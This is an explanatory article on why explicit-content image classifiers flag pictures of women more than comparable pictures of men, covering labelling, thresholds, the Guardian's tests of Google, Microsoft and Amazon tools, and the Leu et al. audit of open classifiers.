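# How the labelling of images makes explicit-content classifiers judge women's bodies as more sexual than men's

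## What explicit-content classifiers do and where a gap between men and women can enter

Explicit-content classifiers are models that score images for nudity, sexual activity or sexual suggestiveness. Engineers also call them NSFW ("not safe for work") detectors. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (2024), Leu, Nakashima and Garcia found that one classifier flagged 18.5% of the harmless pictures of women in one collection and 0.7% of the harmless pictures of men. Most classifiers learn what to flag from images that people or other software have already labelled, so a difference in how they treat men and women may come from the labels, though it can have other sources too.

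Social networks and other websites use explicit-content classifiers to screen what their users upload. Dataset builders use them to remove explicit images from the huge web collections on which developers train other models. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier*, part of a data-preparation toolkit, scores each image in a collection from 0 (safe) to 1. The makers of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million image-text pairs, tuned their filter to miss fewer explicit images, accepting more false alarms, as Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe noted in *Multimodal datasets* (2021). Companies that run image generators check generated pictures before users see them. OpenAI blocks an image if its monitor detects a policy violation, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 returns a black picture in place of one that its safety checker flags.

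When a classifier wrongly flags a woman's post on a platform as explicit, she loses the post or her audience. When a classifier is used to filter a dataset, the same error removes a picture of a woman. Leu and colleagues point out that men often already outnumber women in such collections, by about 2.2 to 1 in MSCOCO, a standard research collection.

### From upload to outcome

Suppose a woman posts on a social network a photograph of herself lifting weights in a sports bra, and the network's software passes it to a classifier, which returns a result for each category it covers. Microsoft's classifier gives one score between 0 and 1 for "adult" images and another for "racy" ones, which it defines as sexual in tone but less explicit. Google's classifier computes a score on the same scale and converts it into one of five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", as Robinson explained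 in *Filtering inappropriate content with the Cloud Vision API* (2016). Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* also lists separate "adult" and "racy" categories. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, describes the company's scores as the model's confidence that the input contains material of the given category. None of these companies' results measures how sexual a picture is.

The score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the value above which the system flags the image. Leu and colleagues write the rule as

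y(I) = 1 if C(I) > th, and 0 otherwise,

where C(I) is the classifier's score for image I, th is the threshold, and y = 1 means a flag. The customer can often choose th. In AWS's *Metrics for evaluating content moderation in Amazon Rekognition*, Amazon's cloud business gives 50 out of 100 as its default and recommends trying several values, because a lower threshold catches more unsafe images and also flags more safe ones. A photograph that scores 0.6 draws a flag at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.7, although nothing in the picture has changed.

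A flag is a prediction, and what happens to the post is a separate step. Meta (2022), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, described an enforcement system that uses the prediction to delete the post, show it to fewer people, or send it to human reviewers. The outcome depends on the category of content as well as the score. Under Meta's *Helping Teens See Age-Appropriate Content*, updated in May 2026, the company removes nudity and explicit sexual activity for everyone, with exceptions for purposes such as protest, education and medicine. It hides from teenagers some images that contain neither but could be seen as suggestive, such as a close-up of someone's buttocks. For users more generally, Meta may reduce the distribution of a picture of someone posing suggestively, even though it breaks no rule.

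The weightlifter might therefore keep her post but lose most of her audience. Users call this shadowbanning, and *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), The Guardian's investigation of commercial detectors, notes that it often happens without their knowledge. Human review can catch some mistakes. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* says customers can send low-confidence predictions, or a random sample, to reviewers. But Meta's *How technology detects violations* says most of the company's removals happen automatically, often before anyone has seen the post. In March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* described a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", with people still writing the policies, training the models and making the highest-impact decisions.

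### How labelled images become a classifier

A developer starts from a category definition, a written description of what belongs in a class such as "nudity" or "racy". A definition of a sentence or two leaves many images undecided, so the developer adds labelling instructions with rules, examples and rulings on edge cases. People called annotators then apply the instructions to label each image. In AWS's sample set-up for labelling a test collection, three workers label every image within three minutes, and the customer recruits them from its own organisation or a public pool. Software merges their answers into one label. Some developers don't use human annotators at this stage. The company Freepik trained its detector on 100,000 images with synthetic labels in four grades from "neutral" to "high", according to *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026).

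NVIDIA's classifier, like several others, builds on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture into a list of numbers. A small network on top learns to turn those numbers into a score. The training program runs labelled images through this network and adjusts its weights so that scores move toward 1 for images labelled "explicit" and toward 0 for the rest. The network receives only the images and their labels, without the definition or the instructions, so it learns whatever regularities connect images to labels, including ones that nobody intended.

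The arithmetic of training can turn a moderate difference in labels into a large difference in flags. Take some type of picture of which a share q carries the label "racy", and suppose that the model cannot tell pictures of this type apart and gives them all the same score p. The usual training penalty then averages

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

per picture, which is smallest when p = q. The best score, in other words, is the share of such pictures that annotators called racy. Now imagine that annotators applied the label to 60 of 100 gym photographs of women and 40 of 100 comparable photographs of men. A model that can tell women from men, and nothing finer, will give the women 0.6 and the men 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5 the system flags every woman and no man. Real models distinguish more finely than this, so the effect is seldom so complete, but a threshold can always widen a gap that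 was smaller in the labels.

Labelling also continues after a classifier is released. Meta said in 2022 that review teams can make the final decision when its technology has low confidence, and that the technology learns from each decision. If reviewers judge women's gym photographs more strictly than men's, those stricter decisions can become training labels.

### Counting mistakes

A classifier's decision counts as a mistake if it differs from the reference label, which is the label that developers or auditors treat as correct when they train or score the classifier. Reference labels usually come from annotators. The flag rate is the share of all images of a group that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. The false positive rate is the share of images with the reference label "safe" that the classifier flags, or FP / (FP + TN), where FP is the number of safe images it flags and TN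 is the number of safe images it passes.

An invented example shows how far the two rates can diverge.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reference label "explicit" | 100 | 20 |
| Flags on explicit images | 90 | 18 |
| Reference label "safe" | 900 | 980 |
| Flags on safe images | 45 | 49 |
| Flag rate | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |

The classifier flags women's pictures twice as often as men's, but its error rates are the same for both, including the tenth of explicit images it misses in each group. According to these reference labels, a larger share of the women's pictures is explicit, and that difference accounts for the whole gap.

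The reference labels may themselves be biased. Suppose that 60 of the 100 pictures of women labelled explicit are gym photographs that the annotators would have labelled safe had they shown men, and that the classifier flags 54 of them. Correcting the labels would turn those 54 true positives into false positives and raise the false positive rate for women to 99 out of 960, or 10.3%, with no change in the classifier. A test can therefore miss a bias if the annotators who supplied its reference labels share that bias with those who labelled the training images.

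A classifier with a low false positive rate can still wrongly flag many images, because safe images vastly outnumber explicit ones on most platforms. In an illustration from AWS, a classifier checks 10,000 images, 50 of them unsafe. It catches 45 of the unsafe images and wrongly flags 150 of the 9,950 safe ones. Its false positive rate is 1.5%, but more than three-quarters of its flags are wrong.

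### Pornography, nudity and suggestiveness

Explicit-content classifiers deal with at least three things that do not always occur together: pornography, nudity and suggestiveness. Pornography depends on purpose. OpenAI, for example, defines its "sexual" category by whether the content is meant to arouse, and excludes sex education and wellness. Nudity depends on which parts of the body are visible, so a photograph of a breast examination can contain nudity without being pornographic. Suggestiveness is a sexual tone that a picture can have without nudity or a sexual act, as when a person in a winter coat strikes a suggestive pose.

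By Robinson's account, Google's engineers were already distinguishing nudity from pornography in 2016, when they trained the "adult" classifier to allow nudity in medical, scientific, educational or artistic settings. That distinction is harder to apply in practice. The Fuller Project's *These creators help millions of people talk about bodies, sex and sexuality* describes the case of Sam Atalanta, a Dutch artist whose drawings of vulvas are used as teaching material. Instagram suspended Atalanta's account, which had about 730,000 followers and was the artist's main source of income. Instagram gave only a vague reason, so it is unclear whether a classifier triggered the suspension.

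Once a rule names the body parts that count, an annotator can check a picture for nudity by looking for them. The choice of parts remains a convention, and Leu and colleagues note that it varies with culture and that statues and classical art complicate it. Even the amount of bare skin is open to measurement. In *Bias at the End of the Score* the researchers use software to divide a pictured person into regions and compute

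skin = A(body) / [A(body) + A(face) + A(clothes) + A(hair)],

where A is the area of each region in pixels and "body" means exposed skin below the face. A man in swimming trunks will usually have a higher ratio than a woman in a one-piece swimsuit. A viewer may still find the woman's picture the more suggestive.

Suggestiveness depends on how a viewer reads the pose, clothing and setting, and on what they associate with the kind of body shown, so no such calculation can settle whether the viewer is right. Abeba Birhane, who researches large image datasets, told The Guardian that people can more or less agree on what a table is, but "you cannot have one single uncontested definition of raciness". A "racy" label therefore records a judgment that can be checked only against another person's judgment.

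### Where a gap can enter

The category definition may itself treat men and women differently. A moderation policy in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) counts visible female nipples as non-sexual nudity and has no corresponding entry for men. Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* policy restricts some images of female breasts that include the nipple, but allows images of breastfeeding, protest and mastectomy scars. A classifier that follows such a rule perfectly will flag a topless woman and pass a topless man. Retraining it to follow the rule more closely would not remove this difference.

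Labelling instructions can introduce a gap between men and women even when the definition they apply mentions neither. The people who write the instructions have to decide whether sports bras, swimsuits and pregnant bellies count as "sexually suggestive", and they also choose the examples. If every example of a suggestive picture shows a woman, annotators may take the category to be about women.

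Annotators rely on their own habits where the instructions leave room for judgement. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told The Guardian that straight men had probably labelled the training photographs for the commercial detectors, and that they may see a picture of a man exercising as fitness but a picture of a woman exercising as racy. The article also raises the possibility that the annotators came from a more conservative culture. Both explanations are conjectures, since the vendors have not disclosed who the annotators were.

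The training images can produce a gap even if every label is defensible. If most of the explicit pictures in a collection show women and most of the safe ones show men, a woman's face helps to predict the label "explicit", and a model trained on that collection may learn to rely on it. The face is then a proxy cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the data but is not part of its definition.

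Pictures of men and women may also differ in what they contain. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) examined nude images from Stable Diffusion models and found that 54% of those showing men cut the figure off at the waist, leaving out the genitals, while only 18% of those showing women covered or omitted them. Even an unbiased classifier could therefore flag the women more often. In photographs, too, it is hard to tell how much of a score reflects the content and how much reflects the detector's bias. In *Large image datasets* (2020), Birhane and Prabhu ran an NSFW detector over the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection long used to train image classifiers, and the highest scores fell in categories where young women predominated. The "bikini, two-piece" category averaged 0.859, but it also held 24 confirmed voyeur pictures from beaches, so some of its contents were objectionable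 regardless of how the detector judged swimwear.

A gap in flag rates is not enough to tell which of these causes is at work. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used a detector's flag rates to study how image generators expose women's bodies, but acknowledged that detectors tend to flag women more in the first place. A high rate for women could mean that the generator undresses them, that the detector flags them too readily, or both. To separate the two, a tester needs pictures of men and women who wear the same clothes, do the same things and expose the same parts of the body.

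## Testing commercial detectors with comparable photographs

Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell their classifiers as closed services, so customers cannot see the training images, the labelling instructions or the model. Anyone with an account can still audit such a service by changing a picture and seeing how the score changes. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes a black-box audit, which uses only inputs and outputs, of five commercial text-moderation services. The researchers sent more than five million queries and found that the services often relied on words for groups of people, such as "black", to predict hate speech. An auditor testing image classifiers varies the person, the clothing or the pose instead of the words.

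### Matched pairs

In a matched-pair test, the auditor compares the scores of two images that differ only in the feature being tested. To test the effect of gender, the ideal pair shows a man and a woman in the same shirt and pose, in the same room and light. To test the effect of a garment, the pair shows the same person with and without it. The auditor sends both images to the service on the same day and records the scores, the date and, if the service gives one, the model version.

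For pair i, the quantity of interest is

d_i = C(W_i) − C(M_i),

where C is the classifier's score, W_i the woman's picture and M_i the man's. The average of d over many pairs estimates how much gender moves the score for that type of picture. If the service returns only a flag, the auditor counts the mixed pairs, in which it flags one picture and passes the other. If gender made no difference, each mixed pair would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the chance that all k of them went the same way would be 2 × (1/2)^k. That is 6.3% for five pairs and 3.1% for six, which is below the customary 5% limit.

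Six pairs are therefore enough to detect a very consistent effect, but only if the auditor chose the pairs before seeing any scores. Someone who tries hundreds of pictures and reports the six most striking pairs has shown that such pairs exist, but not how common they are.

Large gaps between groups can also arise by chance when the groups are small. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) compared a research classifier's errors on TikTok videos in different languages. The classifier wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless clips whose language the software could not identify, and 4 of 46 harmless clips in English. This gap of almost eight percentage points was not significant on a standard statistical test. The test set had 790 clips, but the smallest group's false positive rate was based on only those 12.

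Exactly matched photographs of women and men are hard to find among ordinary pictures. An auditor can stage the pictures, which is slow, or edit one picture into two, which risks leaving traces that affect the score. Running the same pairs through several vendors' tools helps show whether a result is specific to one model. Investigative reporter Hilke Schellmann recommends such comparisons in *Tips for Investigating Algorithm Harm*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network.

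### The Guardian's photographs

Schellmann and Gianluca Mauro, an AI entrepreneur, published their own test of commercial detectors in The Guardian on 8 February 2023. They ran hundreds of photographs through tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The pictures showed men and women in underwear, people exercising, and medical tests involving partial nudity. They concluded that the tools rated women as racier than men in comparable pictures and tagged women in everyday situations as sexually suggestive.

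The article gives results for individual pictures. A dash in the table marks a tool for which it gives none.

| Picture | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two women in underwear | 96% racy | – | – |
| Two men in underwear | 14% racy | – | – |
| Clinical breast examination | 82% "explicitly sexual in nature" | highest raciness score | "explicit nudity" |
| Pregnant belly | 90% "sexually suggestive in nature" | "very likely" racy | – |
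| Man with a bare chest, in long trousers | below 22% racy | – | – |
| The same man wearing a bra | 97% racy | – | – |
| The same man with a bra held beside him | 99% racy | – | – |

The underwear photographs are the only pair in the table that compares women with men. Their scores are so far apart that a platform could set its threshold almost anywhere between 0.14 and 0.96 and still flag the women and pass the men. But the two pictures show different people, and women's underwear usually includes a bra. The gap could come from the women themselves, their clothing, or some other difference between the photographs.

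The photographs of the breast examination and the pregnant belly have no male counterpart in the article, so they are weak evidence of how the tools treat a man and a woman in the same situation, but they do show that the tools make mistakes. The US National Cancer Institute released the examination picture to show how clinicians carry out the procedure, so Microsoft's "explicitly sexual" result is wrong. Amazon's label, which mentions only nudity, is easier to defend. Mistakes on pictures of pregnancy raise the false positive rate for women as a group, even though there can be no matching photographs of men.

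The journalists also tested the tools on pictures by Bec Wood, an Australian photographer of pregnancy, birth and breastfeeding who depends on Instagram for her business. The tools rated some of the pictures as racy, as nudity or as explicitly sexual.

The article's examples show that large differences occur, but not whether the typical photograph of a woman scores higher than the typical photograph of a man. The article gives no overall flag rate for the women's pictures or the men's, and it does not describe how the journalists chose or matched the photographs.

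### The bra test

In January 2023, according to GIJN, Mauro photographed himself to find out what Microsoft's tool was responding to. The tool scored him below 22% for raciness when he was bare-chested and wearing long trousers. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, and was 99% when the bra was beside him instead of on him.

These three pictures are more informative than the underwear pair because they show the same person. The score rose when Mauro put on the bra, even though it covered part of his chest, so exposed skin cannot explain the increase. The score also rose when he held the bra beside him, with his chest as bare as in the first picture, so the increase did not depend on his wearing it. The bra itself most likely raised the score. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told The Guardian that the tool treated a bra as inherently racy instead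 of as something many women wear every day.

Women wear bras far more often than men do, so a classifier that reacts to bras will tend to give women higher scores even if it does not react to their faces or figures. Mauro's test cannot show whether Microsoft's tool also reacted to a woman's face or figure, because every picture showed a man. To test this, an auditor could photograph a man and a woman, each in a plain T-shirt and then in the same T-shirt with a bra held alongside. The difference between their scores in plain T-shirts would measure the effect of the person, and the rise in each score when the bra is added would measure the effect of the garment. If the bra raised the woman's score by more than the man's, the garment's effect would depend on the person.

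Nor can the test show how often the problem arises in ordinary use. Suppose a visible bra appears in a share b_w of harmless pictures of women and a share b_m of harmless pictures of men, and that its presence raises the chance of a flag by r. The garment then adds

(b_w − b_m) × r

to the gap between their false positive rates. If 2% of the women's pictures and none of the men's show a bra, and the bra turns every pass into a flag, the gap grows by two percentage points. On a site that sells underwear it would grow far more. Mauro's photographs suggest that r was large for Microsoft's tool, at least for pictures like his. They contain no information about b_w and b_m, which depend on what people upload.

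Outside testers also cannot determine whether the result came from Microsoft's labelling instructions, its training images or, as Margaret Mitchell suspects, its annotators.

### The companies' replies

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said her team began investigating when the journalists contacted the company. She told The Guardian that the initial results did not suggest a "disproportionately higher rate" of such false positives for women than for men. The article reports no figures from that investigation.

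Crampton's statement and the journalists' scores could both be accurate. She was describing how often the tool made mistakes across the images her team had tested, and a large difference between men and women in an uncommon type of picture has little effect on an overall rate. Mistakes on other pictures could also affect men more and cancel out the difference. Even if the overall rates were equal, the tool could still often misjudge the images of a business whose photographs all show women in sports bras.

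Microsoft's website also changed during the investigation. In June 2021, anyone could drag a picture onto a demonstration page and see its scores. By July the upload button was gone, and testers had to create an account and write code. The article does not establish why. Microsoft's later documentation describes a tool called Vision Studio that again allowed testing in a browser.

Google did not dispute the results. A spokesperson called the area "complex and evolving" and said the company kept improving its SafeSearch classifiers. Amazon replied that content moderation depends on factors such as geography, religious beliefs and cultural experience. It said its product, Rekognition, does not decide whether content is appropriate and only returns labels for human moderators to evaluate. But customers can also use Rekognition to block images automatically.

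LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, said in a statement that it used automated techniques, expert human review and reports from members to remove content that broke its policies. It said its feed algorithms were meant to show members content that helped them professionally. It did not say whether it used Microsoft's classifier to limit the reach of posts. Meta, which owns Instagram, declined to comment.

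### From a score to an audience

Mauro became interested in the subject in May 2021, when his LinkedIn post with a picture of two women in tube tops drew 29 views in an hour instead of his usual 1,000 or so. He posted the same text with a different picture and got 849 views in an hour. In a later experiment, a photograph of two women in underwear received 8 views in an hour and one of two men in underwear received 655. Microsoft's tool had scored the photograph of the women at 96% and the one of the men at 14%.

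Differences of that size are hard to explain by ordinary variation, given Mauro's usual audience. But each comparison involves only two posts. Views are not independent, because people who react to a post or share it bring in more viewers, so 655 views of a post are only one observation of how it fared. The audience also depends on who is online and what else is competing for attention.

If LinkedIn did suppress the women's pictures, the cause may not have been a classifier. A member may have reported the post, or the feed algorithm may have ranked it low as unlikely to interest a professional audience. To separate these explanations, a tester would need many pairs of posts, published in random order and at random times. The tester would also need pictures of men with high raciness scores, to separate the effect of the score from that of gender. Mauro's photograph of himself beside a bra,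 which scored 99%, would be suitable. If high scores suppress posts, it should do about as badly as the picture of the women.

A platform can also favour the sort of picture that a detector rates as racy. *Undress or fail*, by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decisions, examined what Instagram showed to volunteers. They installed a browser add-on that opened Instagram at regular intervals and recorded which posts came first. Between February and May, the monitored creators published 1,737 posts. Pictures with bare skin appeared in 21% of those posts but in 30% of the posts the volunteers saw. Instagram may promote some revealing pictures and hide others, so a high score from a commercial detector is a poor guide to how Instagram will treat a post.

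In an older, larger-scale study, *The Rule of Law on Instagram*, Witt, Suzor and Huggins (2019) examined whether the platform treated similar pictures of women alike. Their software collected images from 14 hashtags, including #curvy, #fitgirl and #postpartum, four times a day, and checked about a month later whether each image was still available. Of 120,866 images, 19.8% were no longer available.

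The researchers drew a sample in which about half the images had disappeared, and picked out 4,944 pictures of women that did not appear to break Instagram's rules. They sorted these by body type using a standard set of photographs. A second person independently sorted 410 of the pictures, and the two sets of results agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

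Witt and colleagues weighted the counts because missing images made up a far larger share of the sample than of Instagram as a whole. Each missing image represented 5.031 images in the full collection, and each surviving image represented 20.095. For underweight women, the 2,169 missing and 1,710 surviving images represented about 10,900 and 34,400 images, which gives a removal rate of 24.1%.

| Body type | Pictures | Missing | Estimated removal rate | Odds of removal relative to "overweight" (95% confidence interval) |
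|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight | 3,879 | 2,169 | 24.1% | 2.48 (2.05 to 3.00) |
| Mid-range | 524 | 235 | 16.9% | 1.59 (1.24 to 2.04) |
| Overweight | 541 | 183 | 11.4% | 1 |

The removal rate across the three groups is 22%. Instagram's false positive rate on these pictures could be anywhere from close to zero to 22%, because the software could not distinguish images that Instagram took down from those that their owners deleted or archived.

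The order of the body types surprised the researchers, because press reports had accused Instagram of favouring thin women. They suggested that pictures of thin women might reach more people and so be reported more often, or that the women who post them might delete more of their own pictures. The differences between the groups are too large to be due to chance, but the study does not show who caused them. It also has no comparison group of men and does not isolate the classifiers' effect, so it cannot confirm or refute the Guardian's claim about gender.

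### Replaced products and recent tests

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Guardian's test of the three companies' services in 2025 or 2026. In January 2026, *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* still cited the 2023 article when it acknowledged that detectors tend to flag women more. The models have changed since 2023, so customers cannot use that year's scores to judge how the services behave today.

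Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* record an upgrade to SafeSearch in February 2020 and the next on 19 December 2024, so the journalists probably tested the 2020 version, which Google has since replaced. The new model was to become the default after 90 days, and customers could keep using the old one for another 90 days.

Amazon has updated its image model several times. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition improves accuracy of content moderation for images* (2022) announced a new version in December 2022, between the journalists' earliest tests and their article, so it is uncertain which version they used. Three months after the article, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition improves accuracy of content moderation for images and videos* (2023) claimed much better detection of several kinds of content, including suggestive content. In February 2024, AWS (2024) introduced another model with 26 new labels. These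 announcements describe general accuracy and do not compare results for women and men.

Microsoft is withdrawing the service that returns its "adult" and "racy" scores. It will support existing customers until 25 September 2028 and advised them to plan their move by September 2026. Its newer moderation product, described in Microsoft's *Content Safety Service*, scores images for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but has no "racy" category. So an auditor could run Mauro's photographs through the new product but could not compare the results directly with his 97% "racy" score.

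A closed service can change a great deal between two tests. HUMAN Protocol's *Google Cloud Vision Evaluation* (2026), a guest post on a technology company's blog, describes sending the same 552 images to SafeSearch in February 2025 and again a year later. The testers counted an image as flagged if the service rated it "possible" or higher in any category. False alarms rose from 15 to 435, and those in the "racy" category from 5 to 366. A new model was due to become the default after the first run and long before the second, so the replacement is a plausible cause. The harmless pictures were "mouse images" and the test has no bearing on gender, but it shows why auditors should date every result and rerun the same pictures later.

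*What counts as harm?* (2026) tested whether commercial image-recognition services could recognise violence against women in 100 thumbnails from pornography sites. The services flagged guns but missed strangulation. The study did not compare pictures of women with pictures of men.

The closest recent comparison by gender is *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026), which compared vision-language models with older NSFW classifiers on photographs annotated for gender. Vision-language models take an image and a written instruction and can give reasons for their decisions. Two models were stricter with pictures of men, and two removed more pictures of women. Reasoning before deciding did not consistently reduce the bias. Because the direction of the gap can differ between models, a result for one vendor's detector should not be applied to another's without a new test.

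## Measuring false alarms by gender in labelled image collections

A handful of photographs can show that a detector makes gross mistakes, but estimating how often it makes them takes thousands of pictures labelled with each person's perceived gender. Leu and colleagues ran three freely available classifiers over two such collections and computed separate false positive rates for women and men. Because the models are open, the researchers could also examine which parts of a picture raised its score.

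### The classifiers and the photographs

The auditors' names for the three models are NSFW-CNN, CLIP-classifier and CLIP-distance.

NSFW-CNN is a convolutional network, an older type of image model. It scores each picture for "porn", "hentai" (sexual anime), "sexy", "neutral" and "drawings". The auditors counted a picture as flagged only when its "porn" score exceeded 0.7, so a picture rated merely "sexy" did not count.

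CLIP-classifier is a small network on top of CLIP. LAION, the organisation behind LAION-400M, provided it alongside LAION-5B, a later and larger collection. It was trained on about 242,000 images from LAION-5B, and LAION did not specify how it chose them. The auditors again set the threshold at 0.7.

CLIP-distance is the safety checker in Stable Diffusion 1.5. It uses CLIP, which turns both words and pictures into lists of numbers, and flags a picture if its numbers are close enough to those for any of 17 undisclosed "NSFW" concepts. The checker was not trained on labelled images.

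The photographs came from MSCOCO and from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), a collection of about 3.3 million captioned pictures from the web. The gender labels for GCC come from *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023), for which three crowd workers looked at a picture cropped to each person and gave the person's perceived gender. All three agreed in 92.5% of cases. Leu and colleagues kept only pictures in which everyone had the same perceived gender, which left 4,037 pictures of women and 7,069 of men from GCC, and 3,611 of women and 8,017 of men from MSCOCO. As a control, they added 11,685 pictures from PASS, a collection of pictures without people.

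The auditors treated every picture as safe, so every flag counted as a false positive.

| Classifier | PASS (no people) | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 0.09% | 1.25% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |
| CLIP-classifier | 0.01% | 18.53% | 0.66% | 5.12% | 0.80% |
| CLIP-distance | 1.12% | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.25% | 1.23% |

(For NSFW-CNN on PASS, the published rate is 0.397%, but 10 flags among 11,685 pictures make 0.09%.)

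CLIP-classifier flagged pictures of women 28 times as often as pictures of men on GCC and about six times as often on MSCOCO. NSFW-CNN made far fewer mistakes, but most of them were also on pictures of women. In MSCOCO it flagged 30 pictures of women and 19 of men, although the collection has more than twice as many pictures of men. CLIP-distance had a gap between women and men of 1.4 percentage points on GCC, which is too large to attribute to chance in samples of this size, and almost none on MSCOCO.

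CLIP-classifier and CLIP-distance both use a frozen CLIP encoder of the same design, so the encoder alone is unlikely to explain the difference between them. CLIP-classifier adds a network trained on labelled images, while CLIP-distance uses a list of concepts. This suggests that the training images or their labels contribute to the larger gap, although the two models' thresholds are not comparable and may also contribute.

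The published figures for CLIP-classifier on GCC are slightly inconsistent. The rates for women and men imply about 748 and 47 flagged pictures, or 795 in all, but the audit's overall count is 834. Even if all 39 missing pictures showed men, the men's rate would rise only to 1.2%, which would not change the conclusion. The MSCOCO counts match.

CLIP-classifier flagged just one of the 11,685 pictures without people, so a developer who tested it only on such pictures would think it nearly perfect. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared a new method with existing detectors, including NSFW-CNN and CLIP-distance, on 442 images. The 237 safe images all came from PASS and none showed a woman, so a test like this cannot reveal false alarms about women.

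### Whether the pictures were safe and comparable

Nobody checked the GCC pictures one by one for explicit content. *Conceptual Captions* (Sharma and Soricut, 2018) describes how Google's software, without human annotators, screened more than five billion candidate images for adult themes, among other things, and kept about 0.06% of them. Crowd workers later recorded gender, age, skin tone, ethnicity, emotion and activity, but not whether a picture was explicit. The reference label "safe" therefore rests largely on the output of an older detector.

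This could bias the result in either direction. If the older detector missed some explicit pictures, and more of them showed women than men, the audit counted correct flags as mistakes and overstated the gap. If the older detector was too strict with women, it had removed many of the harmless pictures of women that the newer classifiers would also have flagged, and the audit understated the gap.

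Missed explicit pictures are unlikely to explain the result for CLIP-classifier. If half of the 748 women's pictures it flagged were in fact explicit, and none of the men's were, the false positive rate for women would be 374 out of 3,663, or 10.2%, which is still about 15 times the men's rate. Leu and colleagues also looked at the flagged pictures and found that most of the pictures of women showed ordinary activities such as sports, eating or posing for a camera, though they did not publish a count. The classifiers flagged few men, and many of those men had features that the auditors associated with femininity or gender nonconformity.

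Which images count as "safe" also depends on what a filter is meant to block. Google's filter targeted pornography, so a lingerie advertisement might have passed it. Flagging that advertisement would be a false alarm to a developer who wants to block only pornography, but correct to one who wants to block suggestive pictures.

A harder problem is that the women and men in GCC were doing different things. Garcia and colleagues found that 42.8% of the women and 21% of the men were posing, while 5.1% of the women and 26.9% of the men were doing sports. A classifier that reacted to posing and ignored gender would still flag more women.

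Simple arithmetic limits how much posing can explain. Let a be the flag rate for people who are posing and b the rate for everyone else, the same for both genders. The ratio of women's flags to men's is then

(0.428a + 0.572b) / (0.21a + 0.79b),

which can never exceed 0.428/0.21, or about 2. Posing could therefore account for the whole gap in CLIP-distance, where the ratio is 1.35, but not for a ratio of 6 in NSFW-CNN or 28 in CLIP-classifier. The bound is approximate, because the activity figures count people and the flag rates count pictures. It also says nothing about clothing. "Posing" covers both a portrait in a suit and a swimwear shoot, and if almost all the swimwear pictures show women, clothing could produce a much larger ratio than posing does.

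Leu and colleagues did not measure how many explicit pictures the classifiers miss, because they knew of no reliable set of labelled explicit images and had ethical concerns about downloading and possessing such material. Without this number, a low false-alarm rate for men is hard to interpret. CLIP-classifier may recognise harmless pictures of men very accurately, or it may give men low scores in general and miss explicit pictures of them too. If it does the latter, a developer who raised the threshold to reduce false alarms for women would let through even more explicit pictures of men.

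### Skin tone and age

The auditors also broke down the false positive rates by perceived skin tone and, for GCC, by perceived age.

| GCC pictures | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Age 0–14 | 15–29 | 30–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 8,607 | 1,048 | 745 | 2,535 | 2,980 | 223 |
| NSFW-CNN | 0.73% | 0.10% | 1.07% | 0.91% | 0.37% | 0% |
| CLIP-classifier | 8.35% | 1.91% | 1.21% | 12.31% | 3.52% | 0% |
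| CLIP-distance | 5.19% | 1.62% | 9.13% | 6.79% | 3.99% | 5.83% |

All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often, including on MSCOCO, where CLIP-classifier's rates were 2.35% for lighter skin and 1.18% for darker. Some of these rates are based on very few pictures, and NSFW-CNN's 0.10% represents a single image. The skin-tone labels are also less certain than the gender labels. On a scale from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, Garcia and colleagues' annotators reached 0.89 for gender, 0.59 for lighter versus darker skin, and 0.44 for age.

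The audit's text and table disagree about which age group was flagged at the highest rate. According to the text, this was children in NSFW-CNN and CLIP-classifier, and young adults in CLIP-distance. In the table, which gives the actual rates, children have the highest rate in NSFW-CNN and CLIP-distance, while CLIP-classifier flags young adults about ten times as often as children. Many of the flagged pictures of children showed babies who were naked or in nappies, so bare skin probably contributed.

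But it can hardly be the main influence on CLIP-classifier, which flagged only nine of the 745 pictures of children. Its errors were concentrated among women in the breakdown by gender and among people aged 15 to 29 in the breakdown by age. This would fit a model that wrongly flags young women most often, but the audit did not combine the categories, so it gives no rate for young women. For the same reason, the difference by skin tone could partly reflect gender or age, if the pictures of lighter-skinned people include a larger share of young women.

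### Heat maps centred on women's faces

To see what the classifiers were responding to, Leu and colleagues made heat maps that colour each part of a picture by its influence on the score. For NSFW-CNN they used Grad-CAM, which works from the network's internal calculations. For the two CLIP-based models they used RISE, which repeatedly covers random patches of the picture and records how the score changes. If the score tends to fall when a patch hides the face, the map marks the face as important.

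For CLIP-classifier, the face was the important region in almost every picture, including some of the more sexual ones. In one picture of a woman beside a man showing much more skin, the map centred on her face. NSFW-CNN's maps highlighted women's faces, hands and people eating. CLIP-distance reacted less to faces and more to food. It flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, presumably because their shapes resemble some of its undisclosed concepts. Neither of the other models flagged the pictures that contained only food.

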